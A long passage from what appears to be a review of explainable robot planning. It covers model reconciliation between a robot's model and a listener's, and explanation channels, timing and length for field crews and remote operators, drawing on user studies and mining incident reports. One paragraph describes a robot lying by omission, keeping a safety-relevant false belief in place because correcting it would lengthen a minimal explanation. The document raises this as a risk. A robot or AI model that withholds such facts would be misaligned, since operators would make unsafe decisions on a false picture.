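The worker only needs to hear about the reading, which raises her estimate for the side passage from 12 to 20 and makes the long way, at 15, her best route. The operator only needs to hear about the pallet, which rules out the corridor and leaves him with the long way at 15 and the side passage at 20. If the rover swapped the two explanations, each of them would hear something they already knew and still think the rover had chosen badly.

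The visitor needs all three facts. If she hears only about the pallet, she will expect the rover to take the side passage, at 12. Adding only the reading or only the rule leaves that figure at 12, because she needs the rule to know that radiation affects the rover's choice of route, and the reading to know that the rule applies there. Until she hears about the pallet, the corridor has the lowest figure, 10, whatever else she learns. With all three facts, she gets 20 for the side passage and 15 for the long way.

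A real visitor would probably guess that the rover prefers to avoid radiation, and she would not need the exact penalty, since any value above 3 makes the longer route better. The formal method doesn't account for guesses like this unless somebody has written them into *L*, so its explanations may include more than people need.

The visitor's explanation is also long because it has to rule out every alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a version in which the robot's plan only has to be at least as good as the alternatives the listener names. If the visitor asks "why not the corridor?", telling her about the pallet is enough. The robot mentions the reading and the rule only if she then asks about the side passage.

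The rover could also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect, which planning researchers call explicable behaviour. Here it would take the side passage to satisfy the worker, raising the plan's cost from 15 to 20, but the operator would still be puzzled because he expects it to take the corridor.

### How short an explanation can be

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their search for minimal explanations on standard planning problems, after randomly deleting conditions and effects from the listener's model. The listener needed only two or three facts out of ten for stacking blocks, and one or two out of ten for a planetary rover. But in delivery problems the listener needed four or five out of five, because nearly every difference affected the plan.

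The search slows down as the number of differences grows, because the program may have to try a great many combinations of facts. For one of the block-stacking problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An operator waiting at a screen would need a faster approximation.

A task can also have several minimal explanations of the same size. The basic search treats them as equally good, but according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others. Engineers can give some facts a higher penalty in the search, but they would have to find out from users what those penalties should be.

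### Explanations that later facts overturn

A listener may accept a minimal explanation and then learn something true that makes the plan look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down.

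A person who does not know what moving requires or what tucking does sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the robot has left out a step, because she still does not know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

This can happen when the listener lacks facts whose effects cancel out, and then learns only some of them. Suppose the rover's cost of 15 for the long way includes a speed limit that adds 6 and a new gate that subtracts 6, and the operator knows about neither. Once he hears about the pallet, he accepts the long way at 15. If he then learns about the speed limit but not the gate, he will calculate a cost of 21 for the long way and 20 for the side passage, and the rover's choice will look wrong again.

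An explanation is monotonic if no remaining difference between the two models can overturn it. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation consists of two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. It leaves out the single fact in the minimal explanation, so a robot cannot always start with the short version and add to it later. Monotonic explanations are probably worth the extra length for an operator who works with the same robot every day and keeps learning about it, but a visitor who will leave in ten minutes is unlikely to need one.

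### Expertise as a more detailed model

The calculations so far assume that the robot knows exactly what the listener believes. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) relaxes this assumption. It treats a less expert listener's model as an abstraction of the robot's, meaning the same model with some details left out. A listener with an abstract model may believe that an impossible plan would work, but never that a workable plan is impossible.

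The possible models form a lattice, a branching diagram with the robot's full model at the bottom and the least detailed model at the top. Each step up removes one detail. In the rover example, the visitor's model is at the top. The worker's and operator's models are each one step above the bottom, but on different branches, because each person knows something the other doesn't.

When the robot does not know where the listener is in the lattice, it starts from the alternative they suggest. The search then runs as follows:

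1. The software discards every model in which the alternative would already fail, because a listener with that model would not have suggested it.
2. It keeps the vaguest of the remaining models.
3. It looks for the smallest set of details that makes the alternative fail in all of those.

The explanation also works for anyone better informed, who hears something they already knew. In one example, a Mars rover drives back to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. He may be unaware of up to four details about its battery and storage. His question leaves six possible models of what he knows, and the software has to check only the two vaguest. It answers that sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent, and leaves out the other details.

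Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the detail that rules out the most remaining alternatives relative to the effort of explaining it. On 30 planetary-rover problems with four alternatives each, its explanations averaged 11.4 changes to the listener's model. The best possible average was 10.9, and explaining every missing detail would have taken about 193. The greedy method took 49 seconds, compared with 204 for the exact search.

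They demonstrated the approach on a robot putting away groceries. The robot could not find a grip that would let it put a jar of sugar on a high shelf, so it planned to hand the jar to a person. In this example, the user's question shows how much detail they can use. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself and is told that it cannot reach the shelf. An expert suggests gripping the jar lower down and is told that the arm would then hit the table.

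The method has two limits that matter in the waste store. First, it rules out alternatives by showing that they would fail. This explains why the rover avoids the blocked corridor, but the side passage would work and is only less efficient, so explaining why the rover doesn't take it requires a version that compares the efficiency of routes. Second, the method assumes that the listener lacks information but has no false beliefs. If the visitor wrongly believes that a door on the long way is locked, the rover's route will look impossible to her. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suggest letting people ask separately about any step they think won't work.

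### What people do with these explanations

In a later user study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory with a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside had different maps because rubble had closed some paths.

In the first experiment, participants played the robot. Each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most of the explanations from one group of 12 people included every difference between the maps, whether or not it affected the plan. A second group of ten, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal explanations. People can evidently find the minimal explanation, but they don't necessarily choose it when they are free to say more. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so it was easy to include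 everything.

The researchers had shown everyone how to mark corrections, so we can't know from the experiment whether people would think of explaining a plan this way unprompted. Many in the first group also added written comments, and some participants compared the cost of the plan with that of an alternative. Others left out facts that the commander could work out by watching, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot has just driven through it.

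In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged plans on the same 12 maps. They earned 50 points for correctly saying whether a plan was the best possible or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong answer and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. These results are encouraging, but the accuracy figures cover only people who chose to ask, and the experiment had no comparison group without access to explanations.

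The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. When their own map showed a better plan than the robot's, people failed to ask for an explanation about 40 per cent of the time. They also asked about a third of the time when the robot's plan was the best one on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues think people failed to ask mainly because they don't reliably find the best plan, and asked unnecessarily partly because the scoring encouraged caution. A robot that explains itself only when the theory predicts confusion would therefore misjudge when to explain quite often, even if it knew the listener's map perfectly.

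People will probably also accept a plan that isn't the best possible one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether plans need to be optimal for people to accept them. It points out that for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as battery charge, finding the best plan is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. An operator may well be satisfied to hear that the longer route is safe and only slightly slower.

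Leaving things out can also make an explanation harder to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of a learned behaviour with descriptions of only how it differed from another behaviour. People were about equally accurate with both, but the complete descriptions generally took less mental effort, judging by response times. To use a list of differences, people have to do the work of combining it with what they already believe. The result concerns learned behaviours rather than planned routes, but it is a reason to test minimal explanations rather than assume they are the easiest.

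### When the robot has to guess what the listener believes

In the search-and-rescue study, the software had an exact record of each participant's map. A working robot rarely has such a record of what its operator knows. Suppose a worker reported the pallet by radio while the operator was out of the room. The rover's software assumes that he heard the report, so its explanation covers the radiation reading, which is already on his screen. The explanation is short and true, but he still expects the corridor at 10 and may conclude that the rover is faulty.

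One remedy is to give an explanation that covers every model the listener might have. Each uncertain fact doubles the number of possible models, so three uncertain facts produce eight models. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe a method that checks only the most restrictive model and the most permissive one, in which everything that might help a plan is true. If the robot's plan works in the most restrictive model and no plan is better in the most permissive, it must be the best plan in all of them. The software adds facts to the explanation until both conditions hold.

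If the rover knows that its listener is either the worker or the operator, but not which, it can satisfy either of them by mentioning both the pallet and the reading. However, the listener will then hear one fact they already knew, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati warn that redundant information can annoy people and may reduce their trust.

The rover can also ask whether the listener has seen the pallet. If they have, it needs to mention only the reading, and if they haven't, only the pallet. Asking saves no time when there are only two facts, because a question and one fact take as long as two facts. It becomes worthwhile when one answer can make a long list unnecessary.

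Asking can also leave a false belief in place. Suppose a pallet is blocking the corridor, but the operator thinks it has flooded. The long way is already the best route in his model, so a minimal explanation would be empty, and he sends a pump when he should send someone to move the pallet. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati acknowledge that a robot could be lying by omission when it uses what people don't know to keep its explanations short. On a hazardous site, it would be wise to correct any false belief that affects safety, whether or not it affects the plan.

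A robot can often infer enough about what a person knows from their question. Someone who asks "why not the side passage?" probably knows about the pallet, since otherwise they would have suggested the easier corridor. They must be missing the reading, the rule or both. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) build on this idea for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. They argue that an assistive robot cannot realistically know the user's whole mental model, because describing it would be far too much work for the user.

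In their system, the user asks why the robot cannot do something, and a language model picks out the object and the action. The system then checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object, and which condition is blocking the action. It gives the first mismatch it finds as the explanation. If someone asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", the answer may be that the robot knows about green mugs but hasn't found one in the room.

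Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 78.8 per cent of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's software, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4 per cent. One of the researchers and a language model marked the answers. The researchers left a study with users for later, so the results show that the system can usually find the right fact, but not whether people understand the explanation.

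A robot can explain its plan with even less knowledge of the listener. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks "why not the side passage?", the planner would find the best plan that uses the side passage, and could report that it costs 20, compared with 15 for the original plan. The robot doesn't have to guess what the operator believes, but he may have to ask again to find out where the extra cost comes from.

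Another option is to learn from experience which explanations work. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe telling people certain facts and asking whether each step of a plan then makes sense. A program learns to predict these judgements and chooses the set of facts that takes the least effort to convey and should make every step acceptable. This works only if later listeners resemble the people who gave the judgements. A robot might also estimate a person's skill from how they act, but skill with the controls would not show whether they have heard about the pallet.

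An explanation that suits the listener can still misrepresent the robot. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies of whether people and robots can attribute beliefs and intentions to each other. All eight tested people's reactions, but none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning. Model reconciliation has an advantage here because it takes its facts from the planner's own model. This also makes it hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, which may have no explicit description of its task to compare with the listener's.

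The robot's model may also be wrong. If the rover's detector is broken, even a formally perfect explanation will persuade the worker to believe a false reading. Besch and colleagues therefore let the user correct the robot. When the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes its record. Accepting the user's word is reasonable for a drawer in their own kitchen, but too risky for a radiation reading in the waste store.

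## Explaining to people who work beside the robot

A worker on site can see a pallet in the corridor but not the route the rover has just chosen. Unlike a remote operator, the worker may also be standing in the rover's path.

Someone working beside a robot often needs to know its next movement more urgently than the reason for its last one. For example, the message "Reversing to the door" gives her time to step aside, while "High radiation in the side passage" explains a turn the rover has already made. The reason can usually wait until she is out of the way, unless it is also a danger to her, as the radiation is here.

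### Working within reach of a machine

*Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) lists a bricklaying robot, a lifting aid and a four-legged inspection robot among the machines that already collaborate with construction workers, although no humanoid robots operate on building sites yet. Site conditions limit how workers and robots can communicate. *Agricultural Robotics* (2018) mentions farm workers with gloves or wet and muddy hands, who would struggle with a touchscreen. It also notes that factories can fence off a running robot, but fields have no such barriers.

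*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision at a mine between a driverless haul truck and a water cart with a driver. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of the water cart was coming the other way and did not know the truck's assigned path. The driver needed to know a few seconds earlier that the truck was going to turn, and the reason for the turn would have been little help.

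WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which workers tried to board driverless trucks that had paused in "exception mode". The trucks were responding to smaller vehicles nearby, each of which projected a safety zone around itself. Once someone deactivated those vehicles, the trucks returned to autonomous mode and could drive on. The trucks would have been safe to approach only in "suspended" mode.

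The workers did not see the lights that showed each truck's mode. The regulator also lists poor understanding of the modes as a contributing cause, and suggests that earlier communication faults may have made the workers less alert to hazards. Even a worker who saw the light would have needed to know that a truck in exception mode can start again by itself. An explanation for a paused robot should therefore include what will make it move again.

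Two incidents are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are, but the University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) also lists over-trust and accidental mode changes among the risks of automation. It predicts that people will need more training than in their previous roles.

### What each channel can carry

A robot can communicate with a person on site in several ways. Some of the limits below, such as sunlight making a projected path hard to see, are practical judgements rather than test results.

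| Channel | What it conveys well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | Current status, urgency | Gives no reason; easy to miss in bright sun or from behind |
| Beeps and tones | Urgency, even to someone looking elsewhere | Give no direction or reason; hard to hear on noisy sites |
| Speech | The next movement, a reason or a request | Noise, ear protection, crews with several languages |
| Text on the robot | The next movement or a short reason | Distance, viewing angle, language |
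| Path projected on the ground | Where the robot will go and the space it will take up | Sunlight, dust, rough ground |
| Augmented-reality headset | Paths and hidden robots, drawn over the wearer's view | Helps only the wearer; must fit with protective gear |
| Vibration from a worn device | That something needs attention now | Carries little detail |
| The robot's own motion | Which way it is about to go | Ambiguous; gives no reason |

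*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these channels on one robot. Online, 210 people watched clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, in situations such as meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, and predicted what it would do next. With no signal, they were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the six possible answers. Body movements such as leaning raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and text to 88.

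People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movements made people much more accurate but slightly less confident, at 4.2. A worker beside a robot that gives no signal may therefore feel fairly sure of its next move and be wrong. Contradictory signals, such as text indicating a right turn while the body leaned left, reduced trust only slightly, so people may not treat a faulty signal as a warning.

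People were no more accurate with two matching signals than with a single explicit one. This is weak evidence against using two signals on site, because participants watched the clips online, without engine noise and with the robot's display enlarged. If a passing truck drowns out the robot's speech, a worker can still see a light.

In-person tests give lower figures. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot that signalled either with a strip of lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. The researchers showed videos of the robot to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 visitors at a Munich science museum. On average, people correctly interpreted 65 per cent of the messages online and 35 per cent at the museum, with the largest drop for the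 lights. The researchers had screened off the museum area to reduce distractions, so the messages could well be harder to interpret at a working site.

Across both settings, 77 per cent of answers identified a coming turn from the humanoid's speech and gestures, but only 33 per cent from a yellow light sweeping along the strip. For a request for attention, the figures were 85 and 39 per cent. Lights signalled an error better than they signalled a turn or a request for attention, with 77 per cent of answers identifying it from pulsing red, though the humanoid still reached 91 per cent. Schreiter and colleagues think people know red as a warning from many settings, while an indicator light loses its meaning when it isn't on a car.

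Lights appeared to work better than speech when a forklift blocked the robot's path. With red lights, 77 per cent of people chose "error", compared with 54 per cent when the humanoid pointed at the forklift and asked people to clear the way. But the possible answers did not include "something is blocking the robot", so the test could not measure the spoken message's main advantage, that it tells a worker what to move.

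The wording of the robot's speech also matters. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes a study by Bautista and colleagues of people passing a robot in a narrow hallway. Novices strongly preferred instructions such as "Please continue moving forwards", while experienced users preferred to hear what the robot would do. A crew that passes the same rover every day will probably want the briefer announcement of what the rover will do.

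Projections avoid some of the problems of words by showing the message where it applies. The same paper reports that when a robotic forklift projected its path and the space it would occupy, people responded faster and felt safer. In another study it cites, people found projected arrows more acceptable than flashing lights. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), signals placed at the task also spare people from turning to a screen, which matters when they are holding a load.

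Augmented reality can do something similar without projecting onto the ground, and *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) argues that it can be clearer than simple lights and sounds, which convey urgency but not direction. However, *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023) notes that it usually requires a headset or see-through display, so a worker who has taken hers off would miss a warning that anyone nearby could see if it were projected. Vibration also requires a wearable device, but *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) reports that it can help people notice a robot's intention and respond faster. It seems a good way to make a worker in ear protection look up, as long as another channel then conveys what is happening.

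A robot can show what it intends to do through its motion, without extra equipment. Engineers can make an arm exaggerate its movement towards one object and away from the others, so that people can tell sooner where it is reaching. Gestures are riskier because people may misread them. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched online as a robot failed to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. When it shook its head without moving its arm, viewers wanted to know why it had disobeyed, apparently because they took the gesture as a refusal rather than a sign that it couldn't reach the cup.

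### When people want a reason

A robot that explains itself all day will annoy a crew, even through a clear channel, so it also needs a way to decide which actions to explain. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. They showed 186 people 16 videos and asked after each one whether and how the robot should communicate. The options included explaining why, apologising and asking for help.

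*HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, the study's data page, lists the seven types of situation in the videos: errors, inabilities, uncertainty, inefficient actions, breaches of social norms, unforeseen circumstances and ordinary successes. Participants rated explaining why as one of the two best responses in every type except ordinary successes. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

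Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant link between people's preferences and individual factors such as their attitude to robots. This suggests that a robot could decide whether to explain mainly from the situation, without first assessing the listener. But participants gave their views after each interaction, so designers cannot learn from the study whether the robot should have spoken before, during or after its action.

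In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) looked more closely at surprise. They had 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members read about a robot doing kitchen chores. In one scene, a person asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a table nearby, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first.

Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If half of people want an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77 per cent would want one at the next. The estimate comes from 120 answers by only 33 people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

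Participants also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

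The low score for stating only the action does not contradict the case for announcing the next movement. These participants had already read what the robot was doing, so stating it told them nothing new, and the robot could not run into them. "I am going to the dishwasher" would be very useful to someone standing in front of the dishwasher with a tray of glasses.

### Detecting and explaining a surprising action

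Wang and colleagues turned these results into two procedures for a BDI agent, one for deciding when to explain and one for choosing what to include.

The first keeps a simple model of what a person expects. For each action *a*, the set N(*a*) contains the actions that the person expects to come next. When the robot adopts a plan with the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, it checks each neighbouring pair:

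1. If *a*ᵢ₊₁ is in N(*a*ᵢ), the robot carries on without comment.
2. If *a*ᵢ₊₁ is not in N(*a*ᵢ), the robot marks it for explanation.
3. It then adds *a*ᵢ₊₁ to N(*a*ᵢ), so that the same pair will not trigger another explanation.

Engineers can start with empty sets, so the robot explains every new pair of actions once. They can also fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. Each person can have their own sets, since someone who ordered the cleaning won't expect the same actions as someone who has just walked in.

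The second procedure collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans that contain it. It then steps forward through the plan until it finds an action that changes one of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to that point. In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and opening the door changes it, so the robot could say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it."

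Both procedures need little computation and use information that a BDI agent already has. But the first has a serious weakness at a site like the waste store, because it records pairs of actions without the reasons for them. Suppose the rover turns away from an aisle because of a pallet and explains this to the worker. The pair "reach the aisle, turn away" now counts as expected. If the rover turns away next week because of a radiation leak, the procedure will not trigger an explanation, even though the worker needs to know about the leak. Storing the reason with each pair would solve this.

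The procedure also treats an action as familiar to a worker after one explanation, even though she may have been using a drill at the time and heard nothing. On a noisy site, it would be safer to update the set only after she acknowledges the message. Wang and colleagues ran the procedures on a simulated household robot and left tests with real robots and a wider range of users for later.

Another way to detect surprise is to watch the person. Wachowiak's *When, What, and How to Explain?* describes work on using eye gaze to detect confusion and its source. This may work better in a kitchen than on a building site, where safety glasses can hide a worker's eyes and she may be looking at her own task when the robot does something odd.

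### Timing and length together

An explanation's length affects how people react to its timing, and vice versa, but designers often choose the two separately. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 online viewers a robot fetching screws for gearbox kits in a mock factory. An experimenter caused three problems by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the screw tray out of reach.

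One version of the robot said only that it could not complete its task. After failing, a second version said which step had gone wrong, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. A third continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan and explained the problem as soon as an assumption proved false. The table gives the percentage of viewers who correctly identified the cause.

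| Problem | No reason | Reason after failure | Reason before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24 | 38 | 63 |
| Screw bin moved | 59 | 57 | 73 |
| Tray out of reach | 33 | 39 | 81 |

The early explanations were clearly better, but they were also more informative, giving the underlying cause of the failure rather than the step that failed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. In practice, early explanations may often be more informative, since the check that predicts a failure also identifies its cause.

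The two late messages can be compared more directly because they came at the same point. Viewers still rated the timing as more appropriate when the message gave a reason, at 4.35 out of 7 compared with 3.76. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then announced its failure without any explanation. People apparently tolerate a delay better if they learn something at the end of it, although viewers' answers on whether the robot should have spoken sooner did not differ significantly between the two versions.

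Brief messages seem to work best while the robot is acting, with more detail when its plan changes. For *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi had 85 people judge scenes of a robot folding and moving clothes. Short explanations given in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations given when the plan changed. For the rover, this would mean "Turning left" at an ordinary corner and a sentence about radiation when it abandons its route.

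*Levels of explanation* (Kumar, Keidar and Edan, 2024) tested the length and timing of a robot's messages, with and without time pressure. Sixty students used a remote computer to steer a telepresence robot, a wheeled machine with a screen and cameras, through a simulated clinic. Whenever the robot met an obstacle, it stopped and told the students how to drive around it. The paper calls these messages explanations, but they were driving instructions and gave no reasons.

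Each student tried all three levels:

- **High:** eight detailed instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees", each given after the student had completed the last.
- **Medium:** four combined instructions, such as "Turn left and move forward", also given one at a time.
- **Low:** a single sentence before the manoeuvre, "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left".

Half the students had 70 seconds to get past each obstacle. For them, the high and medium levels did not differ significantly on any measure, including collisions, completion time and trust. The other half had no time limit, and they collided less often and made fewer wrong movements with the high level than with the medium one. They also asked for help less often and found the instructions more adequate, but they were not significantly faster. In both groups, the low level was significantly worse than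 the others on every measure.

Giving instructions one at a time therefore seems to matter more than giving every detail. But the low level also left out when to move forward, so some of its poor results may come from missing content rather than bad timing.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. Kumar and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and finding a significant difference in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The students under time pressure were divided, with 43 per cent preferring the high level and 40 per cent the medium. Some found that detail calmed them, while others felt it slowed them down. A crew could reasonably have a setting for the level of detail, as long as the setting cannot switch off warnings of movement.

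### From online viewers to field crews

None of the three studies by Wachowiak, Wang and Kumar and their colleagues tested a field crew working beside a robot. The studies had 279 participants in total. At most 219 were lay people, who watched videos or read descriptions of robots doing everyday tasks such as picking things up or clearing a table. The other 60 had all programmed robots before, and steered one from a distance.

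Crews probably also want a reason when the robot surprises them, because Miller found that people in general ask why-questions about things that surprise them. But crews will be surprised by different things than visitors are. A worker who has seen the rover take the outer route fifty times needs no explanation for it, but may be alarmed by a short pause that a visitor would not notice.

The preferences about length are less likely to carry over. A person at a computer loses a few seconds by reading a detailed explanation, while a worker guiding a heavy load has to take her attention off the load. The participants also had no trouble receiving the messages, whereas the workers at the mine did not notice the lights on the trucks in front of them. Kumar's finding about giving instructions step by step is more promising for a crew, since people have less to remember while their hands are busy.

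Tests with working crews are possible. *Robot-assisted fruit harvesting* (Guevara, Wariyapperuma and colleagues, 2024) reports a real-world usability study of robots that carry crops for fruit pickers. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) describes a trial with six professional strawberry pickers and two robots on a commercial farm in California. The software that predicted when to send a robot served only the pickers who pressed a button, so its usefulness depended on them remembering to press it while they worked.

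Before that trial in a commercial harvest, the strawberry researchers ran the robots on a campus field with simulated requests, then had lab members gather fake strawberries. Researchers could test explanations in the same stages. They would learn on campus whether people understand a message, and during the harvest whether pickers notice it while bending over the plants with both hands full.

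## Explaining to remote operators

Remote operators are out of the robot's way and can usually read more than field workers can, but nearly everything they know about the site comes through the robot's sensors, a data link and a screen. If they miss a message from the robot, they can't look up and see where it is, as a fruit picker can. Explanations for them therefore have to make up for some of what they would see and hear on site.

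### What distance removes

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) relates distance to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and predicting. Sensors capture the scene, software transmits it and a display rebuilds it. Each step can delay or distort the scene, and the operator's commands pass through similar steps on the way back. The table matches each loss with the level of awareness it probably damages most.

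| What distance removes | Level most damaged | What an explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct perception | Perceiving | What the robot sensed, with an image or reading the operator can check |
| Bandwidth | Perceiving | The few facts behind the decision, and when the robot recorded them |
| Surrounding context | Understanding | Why those facts matter for the task |
| Immediate feedback | Predicting | What the robot will do next, and what would change that |

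Remote operators can lack even basic knowledge that someone standing beside the robot would have. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 expert operators of remote machinery. In nuclear work, operators can lose track of which way gravity pulls after they rotate a camera view. If they then switch force feedback back on and brace in the wrong direction, the remote arm falls, and they have less than a second to stop it hitting something.

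Underwater vehicles without a cable often communicate by sound. One of the operators reported delays of up to a minute on such a link because signals have to be sent one at a time. He could use it only for safety checks and high-level commands. When bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry in a given time) is this limited, the robot has to choose which facts to send, so the operator may be reading an explanation based on incomplete or old data.

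Missing context mainly affects understanding. If someone wheels a drum past the rover in the waste store, the remote operator may correctly read the higher radiation level but can't tell whether a passing drum or a leak caused it. A worker in the aisle could see the cause at a glance. An explanation such as "The reading rose for 20 seconds while an object passed" would give the operator some of that context.

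Delayed feedback makes prediction harder. When bomb disposal operators use a robot to pull open a car door, its grip can slip as the door swings. One operator told Louca and colleagues that with a delay of one or two seconds, he might not notice a slip until it was too late to prevent it. A rover moving at half a metre per second would travel 30 metres during a one-minute delay, so "I am turning left" would describe a turn it had already finished. A message such as "I will follow the outer wall and reach Waypoint B at 10:55" would still be useful when it arrived.

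### Several reasons in few words

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University have studied explanations for remote operators in several projects, beginning with MIRIAM, the chat interface that takes its reasons from an expert's commentary. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested it online with 21 people who worked on underwater vehicles, including operators and software engineers.

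Every participant watched three videos of missions in which an operator asks MIRIAM why the vehicle is or isn't doing something. The researchers varied how many reasons MIRIAM gave and how detailed each was between groups of seven people. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much the explanations had improved their understanding and whether the explanations were worth reading. They rated their trust at the end.

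| Version | Example of an answer | Understanding | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or a move to the safe depth of 5 metres | 5.31 | 5.76 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 5.00 | 5.62 | 68% |
| Several brief reasons | A GPS fix, or a move to the safe depth | 5.86 | 6.24 | 72% |

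Explanations that gave several brief reasons improved understanding significantly more than either of the other versions. The differences in trust and in whether the explanations were worth reading were not significant.

Giving only one reason caused trouble in the second video, where the most likely reason changed as more data came in. This made MIRIAM seem inconsistent, whereas the people who had seen a list of reasons already knew about the second possibility. However, the single-reason group's ratings of how well they understood how the vehicle worked rose from video to video, and were the highest of the three groups by the end. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that single reasons might suit less urgent situations.

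Detail probably added little because these people already knew the vehicles well. Before the test, they rated their understanding above 6 out of 7. Kulesza and colleagues had earlier tested explanations of song recommendations on people with no special training, and found that explanations worked best when they were both complete and detailed. A newly hired operator may therefore want the more detailed version.

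The result is a useful starting point, but participants rated their own understanding and were not tested on whether they could predict what the vehicle would do. The researchers also pooled ratings from the three videos, so the significance tests may overstate the amount of independent evidence from seven people per group.

A list of possible reasons also has to convey how likely each one is. Weather forecasters routinely use words such as "probable", but informal feedback from MIRIAM's users suggested that such words might lower confidence in the system, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues thought they might be unsuitable for critical, high-risk work. All three versions in the experiment used MIRIAM's confidence labels instead, so it didn't test whether labels work better than words.

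Lower confidence may also be the right response. If a reason has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, an operator who treats it as certain will be wrong four times in ten. The researchers set the boundaries between the labels in consultation with the expert. It would be sensible to check how often the "high confidence" reasons are correct before relying on the labels.

### Events without causes

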